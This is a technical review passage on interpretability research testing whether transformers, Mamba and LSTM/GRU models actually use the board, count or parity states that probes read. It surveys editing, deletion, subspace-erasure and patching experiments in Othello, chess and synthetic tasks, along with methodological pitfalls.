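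The experiment would also have to probe the recurrent memory, and a linear probe may not be enough. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained probes for tasks such as sentence classification on the raw final memory of a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters, and the probes learned only to predict the most common class. Wang and Reid read concepts from Mamba's memory, but without a trained probe. If a probe failed to find the boxes in raw memory, the memory might still hold information about them.

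## Whether the models use the state that probes find

A probe can show that a model's vectors contain the state, but later layers may never use it. A layer that works out the legal moves can leave traces of the board as a by-product. A model can also hold the same quantity in two places and use a different copy from the one the probe reads. Some results suggest that models don't always use the state that probes find. Editing the board in the one-layer Othello transformer did not change its moves, and none of the five architectures that Vafa and colleagues tested relied on the board when learning a new task. All five did better on a simpler "lattice" problem with far fewer states, though the transformer consistently did worse than the recurrent models.

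To test whether a model uses the state, researchers can edit a vector so that a probe reads a different state from it, and see whether the model's output changes to match. They can also delete the directions that probes read and measure how much accuracy the model loses, or copy in a vector from a run on a different input and see whether the model's answer changes to match that run's. A successful edit or copy shows that later layers respond to what is in the vector. Deletion instead tests whether the model can do the task without those directions.

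### Editing the Othello board

Suppose Black opens with D3. White can then play C3, C5 or E3. If the disc on D5 were white instead of black, White could play C3, D2, E3 or F3. If a model computes its predictions from an internal board state, changing D5 from black to white in its internal vectors should make it stop predicting C5 and start predicting D2 and F3, although the transcript still contains only "D3".

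Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran this kind of test on OthelloGPT. Their probe was a small two-layer network, so they had no single direction to push along. They adjusted the vector x in small steps instead:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board, and α is the step size. Editing one layer wasn't enough. In one of their examples, the next layer changed the edited disc back, presumably because attention brought in information from earlier tokens, whose vectors still matched the real game. They therefore repeated the edit at the latest token in every layer from the fourth upwards.

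To score an edit, they compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves on the model's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Both lists have the same length, so each illegal move on the model's list leaves out a legal one and adds two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right list. Over another 1,000 positions that could never arise in legal play, the average was 0.06. Those boards can't have been in OthelloGPT's training data, so it must have a fairly general way of getting from a board to its legal moves.

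To find out which squares matter for a prediction, Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if good play depends on the whole position.

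With the labels "mine" and "yours", an experimenter can edit the board state by adding a single vector at each layer, such as the probe's direction for "D5 is mine". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports an average of 0.10 errors after changing a disc's colour this way and 0.02 after emptying a square, against about 2.7 without an edit. The method still worked late in the game (0.11 errors), when the legal moves sometimes appear at a lower layer than the complete board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49 by subtracting the direction that marks a disc as just flipped. This edit is less precise, but it shows that the model uses its record of flips as well.

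More recently, in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg changed several squares at once with almost no errors. However, they tried every combination of ten edit strengths for each test position, so the result shows that some setting works in each position, not that one setting works for all.

These experiments edited several or all layers at once, so they don't show which layers use the board state. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. In a conference presentation of that work, Hazineh and Zhang conclude that the models use the linearly encoded board state only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

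### Removing a piece in chess

Karvonen tested the two chess transformers by deleting a piece from their internal board state. He sampled a move from the model, for example a white pawn from c2 to c3. He then subtracted the "my pawn" direction of the c2 probe from the residual stream, left the transcript unchanged, and sampled five new moves. The edit works if those moves are legal on a board without the pawn. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

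| Model | Original board, no edit | Original board, edited model | Board without the piece, no edit | Board without the piece, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 99.9 | 85.4 | 40.5 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | 99.8 | 81.8 | 41.0 | 90.4 |

Even without an edit, about 41% of moves were still legal when the piece disappeared, because the model sometimes moved another piece. In the larger model, the edit cut the share of illegal moves from 59.5% to 8%.

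The edit seems to make the model treat c2 as empty, rather than merely suppress moves by the pawn there. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger model's moves are illegal on the original board, but only 8% are illegal on the board without the piece. At least 6.6% of its moves are therefore legal only if the piece is gone, such as a queen move from d3 to c2. However, in the example with the c2 pawn, the edit also made the other pawns harder for the probes to read.

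Davis and colleagues ran nearly 500,000 edits of the same type on their 12-layer chess transformer and report an 88% success rate. This rate is the average share of the model's probability that falls on legal tokens for the edited board, not the share of edits that worked. Without an edit, the model puts an average of 99.7% of its probability on tokens that are legal on the original board and 41.0% on tokens that are legal on the board without the piece. The edit raises the second figure to 88.8%, with a standard deviation of 19 points, so some edits did much worse than the average.

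Their control shows that the direction of the edit matters, not only its size. Adding the probe's vector left the model's top prediction unchanged 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length. Edits built from sparse autoencoders, which Davis and colleagues thought might separate the pieces more cleanly, barely improved on the 41%.

Davis and colleagues also edited two pieces at once. After 1.e4 d5, the model puts 75.8% of its probability on capturing the d5 pawn. They added and subtracted probe directions to put that pawn back on d7 and advance the e7 pawn to e5, which leaves White's e4 pawn with no legal move. The model then put 76% on moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing on moving the e4 pawn.

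### Recurrent models: a count, but no board

A literature search found no equivalent edit of a board in Mamba, an LSTM or any other recurrent model. HaileyStormC added a vector to the chess Mamba's activations, calculated as the average activations over games the model had won minus the average over games it had lost. This gave slight improvements in some settings. But adding such a vector can only test whether the model's strength of play can be steered, not whether Mamba uses a record of where the pieces stand.

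In the closest experiment on an LSTM, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) edited a count. For *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, they trained GRUs, LSTMs and two-layer transformers on sequences of 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger token, after which the model has to output one response token per item and stop. Suppose one run has read five items and another nine. If the model keeps a count in memory, moving the count from the second run into the first should make the first produce nine responses.

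Grant and colleagues trained a rotation matrix Q to move the count without disturbing anything else. In the rotated memory Qh, one block of numbers should hold the count and the rest should hold everything else. They swapped that block between two runs, rotated the memory back and let the model continue. They scored a trial as correct only if every later response token and the end-of-sequence token matched the transplanted count.

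In the recurrent models, the swap worked best when it was based on a single count that rises with each item, falls with each response and ends at zero. In a GRU, a more flexible linear version of the method succeeded in over 95% of trials. In a small LSTM with a width of 20, swapping along a single learned direction moved the count in 82.6% of trials. Two of that LSTM's memory values also tracked the count closely and would have been useful to a probe. Copying just those two values moved the count in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors had no consistent pattern.

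The transformers behaved differently. When Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector after the first layer, at the latest token, with one from another run, transformers without position encodings continued as if nothing had changed, because they recount the items from the tokens at every step. People usually expect this contrast between the two designs, and here interventions support it on a matched task. But Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer with too few attention layers can only recount, so the result may not hold for deeper ones. They didn't test a state-space model.

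### Deleting one direction removes nothing

Deletion experiments usually start from the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, and remove it from the vector h while the model runs:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Jiang shows that the deletion doesn't remove the state, so the resulting drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs it. Researchers have read a large drop as evidence that the model needs the state and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

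Suppose a model stores the parity y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new probe fitted to the edited vectors still recovers y perfectly from the second number. The model's accuracy collapses if its later layers read the first number and doesn't change if they read the second. Since y is still available in both cases, the experiment can't show whether the model needs it.

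Jiang refitted the probe after every such deletion in the transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU models from the parity, permutation and bracket tasks. For Mamba's last layer on parity, the probe's score (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. In 58 of 60 trained models, the refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original. On brackets, the models lost close to a third of their accuracy after one deletion, while on parity and permutations they lost at most 4.9%.

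A probe's direction can also be a poor target because the probe may rely on numbers that hardly vary. Jiang's probes rescale each number in the vector before fitting, which makes this possible. In the pretrained Mamba fine-tuned on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random direction. Deleting it lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%, which could easily be mistaken for proof that Mamba ignores parity.

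### Erasing the whole subspace

A more thorough test is subspace erasure. Jiang fitted a probe, deleted its direction, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. He then removed all those directions from the running model at the first layer where the state is fully readable. Deleting 100 directions could damage any model, so as a control he deleted the same number of random directions.

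The table shows the percentage of its above-chance accuracy that each model lost, averaged over four seeds. The figures in brackets are for random directions. On the bracket task, erasure always reached the limit, and deleting that many random directions greatly reduced accuracy, so that column shows the loss after erasing 32 directions.

| Model | Parity | Permutations | Brackets, 32 directions |
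|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5 (0.1) | 96.8 (3.9) | 82.9 (3.8) |
| Mamba | 46.4 (0.0) | 97.4 (1.0) | 56.4 (3.2) |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2 (0.0) | 98.1 (2.1) | 67.2 (1.0) |
| LSTM | 96.5 (0.0) | 92.5 (0.0) | 57.1 (28.1) |
| GRU | 77.9 (2.4) | 85.3 (2.8) | 72.6 (14.0) |

In nine of the ten parity and permutation cells, erasure reduced the model's performance by 78% to 98%, while erasing random directions reduced it by less than 4%. Deleting a single direction had seemed not to affect the same models. On brackets, the transformer and the two state-space models also clearly depend on the erased directions. The evidence for the LSTM and GRU is weaker because random deletions also reduced their performance.

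Some of these erasures were incomplete. After Jiang removed 100 directions from the LSTM, a fresh probe still read parity correctly 86% of the time. By his own argument, the LSTM's 96.5% loss in performance then shows only that it needs something in those directions, not necessarily parity. The result for Mamba-2 is the clearest, because fresh probes fell to within two points of chance on both parity and permutations, and the model lost nearly all of its performance.

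The original Mamba on parity is the exception, with an average loss of 46% and a standard deviation of 40 points. In one of its four runs, 23 deletions lowered the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, about chance, but the model still solved the task perfectly. The deletions were at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and a linear output remain. Either the normalisation turned a nonlinear trace of the parity into a linear one, or the model used a linear trace too weak for the probe to find. Jiang doesn't treat this as a property of Mamba, because there were only four seeds and the spread was about as large elsewhere.

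He repeated the test on the fine-tuned pretrained models, deleting up to 256 of their 768 directions. On parity, Pythia-160M lost 71% and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance before the limit, so a complete erasure might have caused larger losses. On brackets, Pythia lost 92%, but this is hard to interpret because it lost 42% from random deletions. Mamba lost 71%, compared with 10% for random directions.

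### Copying a late vector in Mamba

Jiang also tested whether a single vector is enough to determine Mamba's answer. He paired sequences with different correct answers at a position in the middle. He ran the fine-tuned Mamba-130M on both, then copied the residual-stream vector at that position from one run into the other, just before the last of the 24 layers. The measure is the score that the model gives to the first sequence's answer:

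recovery = (score after copying − score before copying) / (score in the first run − score before copying)

A recovery of 0% means the copy had no effect, and 100% means it fully restored the first run's score. Across 200 pairs for each of four seeds, recovery averaged 97.5% on parity and 98.4% on brackets.

The vector therefore contains nearly everything the answer depends on, even though the last layer's recurrent memory still came from the wrong sequence. But this was to be expected so close to the output, where the vector may already contain the finished answer. The test doesn't show how Mamba carried the state from token to token up to that point. To show that, an experimenter would have to copy the recurrent memory and check whether all the later answers follow the other run, as Grant and colleagues did with the count in GRUs and LSTMs. The patching results also cover only Mamba, so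 they don't compare it with Pythia.

### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

On the bracket task, Jiang deleted each layer's probe direction in turn to test whether a deletion does the most damage at the layer where the state is easiest to read. In the table, layers are numbered from 0 and losses are percentages of accuracy above chance.

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
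|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

In all three models, deleting a direction causes the largest loss several layers before probe accuracy peaks. The contrast is sharpest in Mamba, where the loss falls from 46% to under 1% between layers 19 and 23 while probe accuracy climbs to 99%. Later layers may write more copies of the depth into the stream, so that deleting one direction matters less and less.

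In chess, Davis and colleagues similarly found that edits had little effect before layer 3 and worked best between layers 3 and 7, whereas their probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8. They suggest that an edit can come too early, before the model has worked out the board state, or too late, after the model has used it.

The gap in Jiang's table depends partly on how the most readable layer is chosen. Probes read bracket depth from Pythia-160M almost perfectly from about layer 6 onwards, so the later layers nearly tie and the last one happens to score best. Jiang recommends using the first layer within half a point of the best instead. By that rule, depth becomes readable between layers 6 and 10 in Pythia-160M, depending on the seed, and between layers 20 and 23 in Mamba. Pythia's largest loss, at layer 7, is then within its range, and Mamba's is just before its range. The losses also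 vary a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 points.

Because this sweep deletes one direction at a time, it measures how fragile each layer is, not how much the model depends on the state there. Comparing that dependence across layers would require fully erasing the state at every layer, which Jiang did not do.

### Reading one vector and editing another

An intervention also has to change the same vector that the probe reads. This is easy to get wrong with Mamba's software because each block returns its own output and the incoming stream separately. Suppose a probe reads parity from the sum of the two, but the experimenter deletes the parity direction only from the block's output. The next step adds the incoming stream, which still carries that direction, so the sum still contains part of it. The model's accuracy hardly changes, and it looks as if Mamba doesn't use parity.

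Jiang's earlier analysis had suggested that deleting the probe's direction does little harm at any layer of the pretrained Mamba. He got this result because he fitted the probe on one vector and deleted the direction from another. When he used the same vector for both, Mamba's largest loss on brackets was 46%, more than Pythia's 30%.

The stream changes most across blocks at either end of the network (by over 90%, as noted earlier), so the error is large at the last layers, where recurrent models often seem to concentrate the state. Pythia's code can cause another error, because the last vector it saves has already gone through a final normalisation, while an edit to the last block acts before that normalisation.

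Jiang avoids both problems by always reading the stream after the block. To edit the stream, he calculates the block output that gives the sum he wants.

The mismatch can distort a layer profile even without any edits. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the parity scores for Jiang's four-layer Mamba are 0.11, 0.21, 0.45 and 1.00, from first layer to last. A probe that mistakenly reads the returned stream would read every layer one block early, so its scores for the last three layers would be 0.11, 0.21 and 0.45. Parity would then never seem fully readable in Mamba, and a transformer probed at the right place would appear to track it far better.
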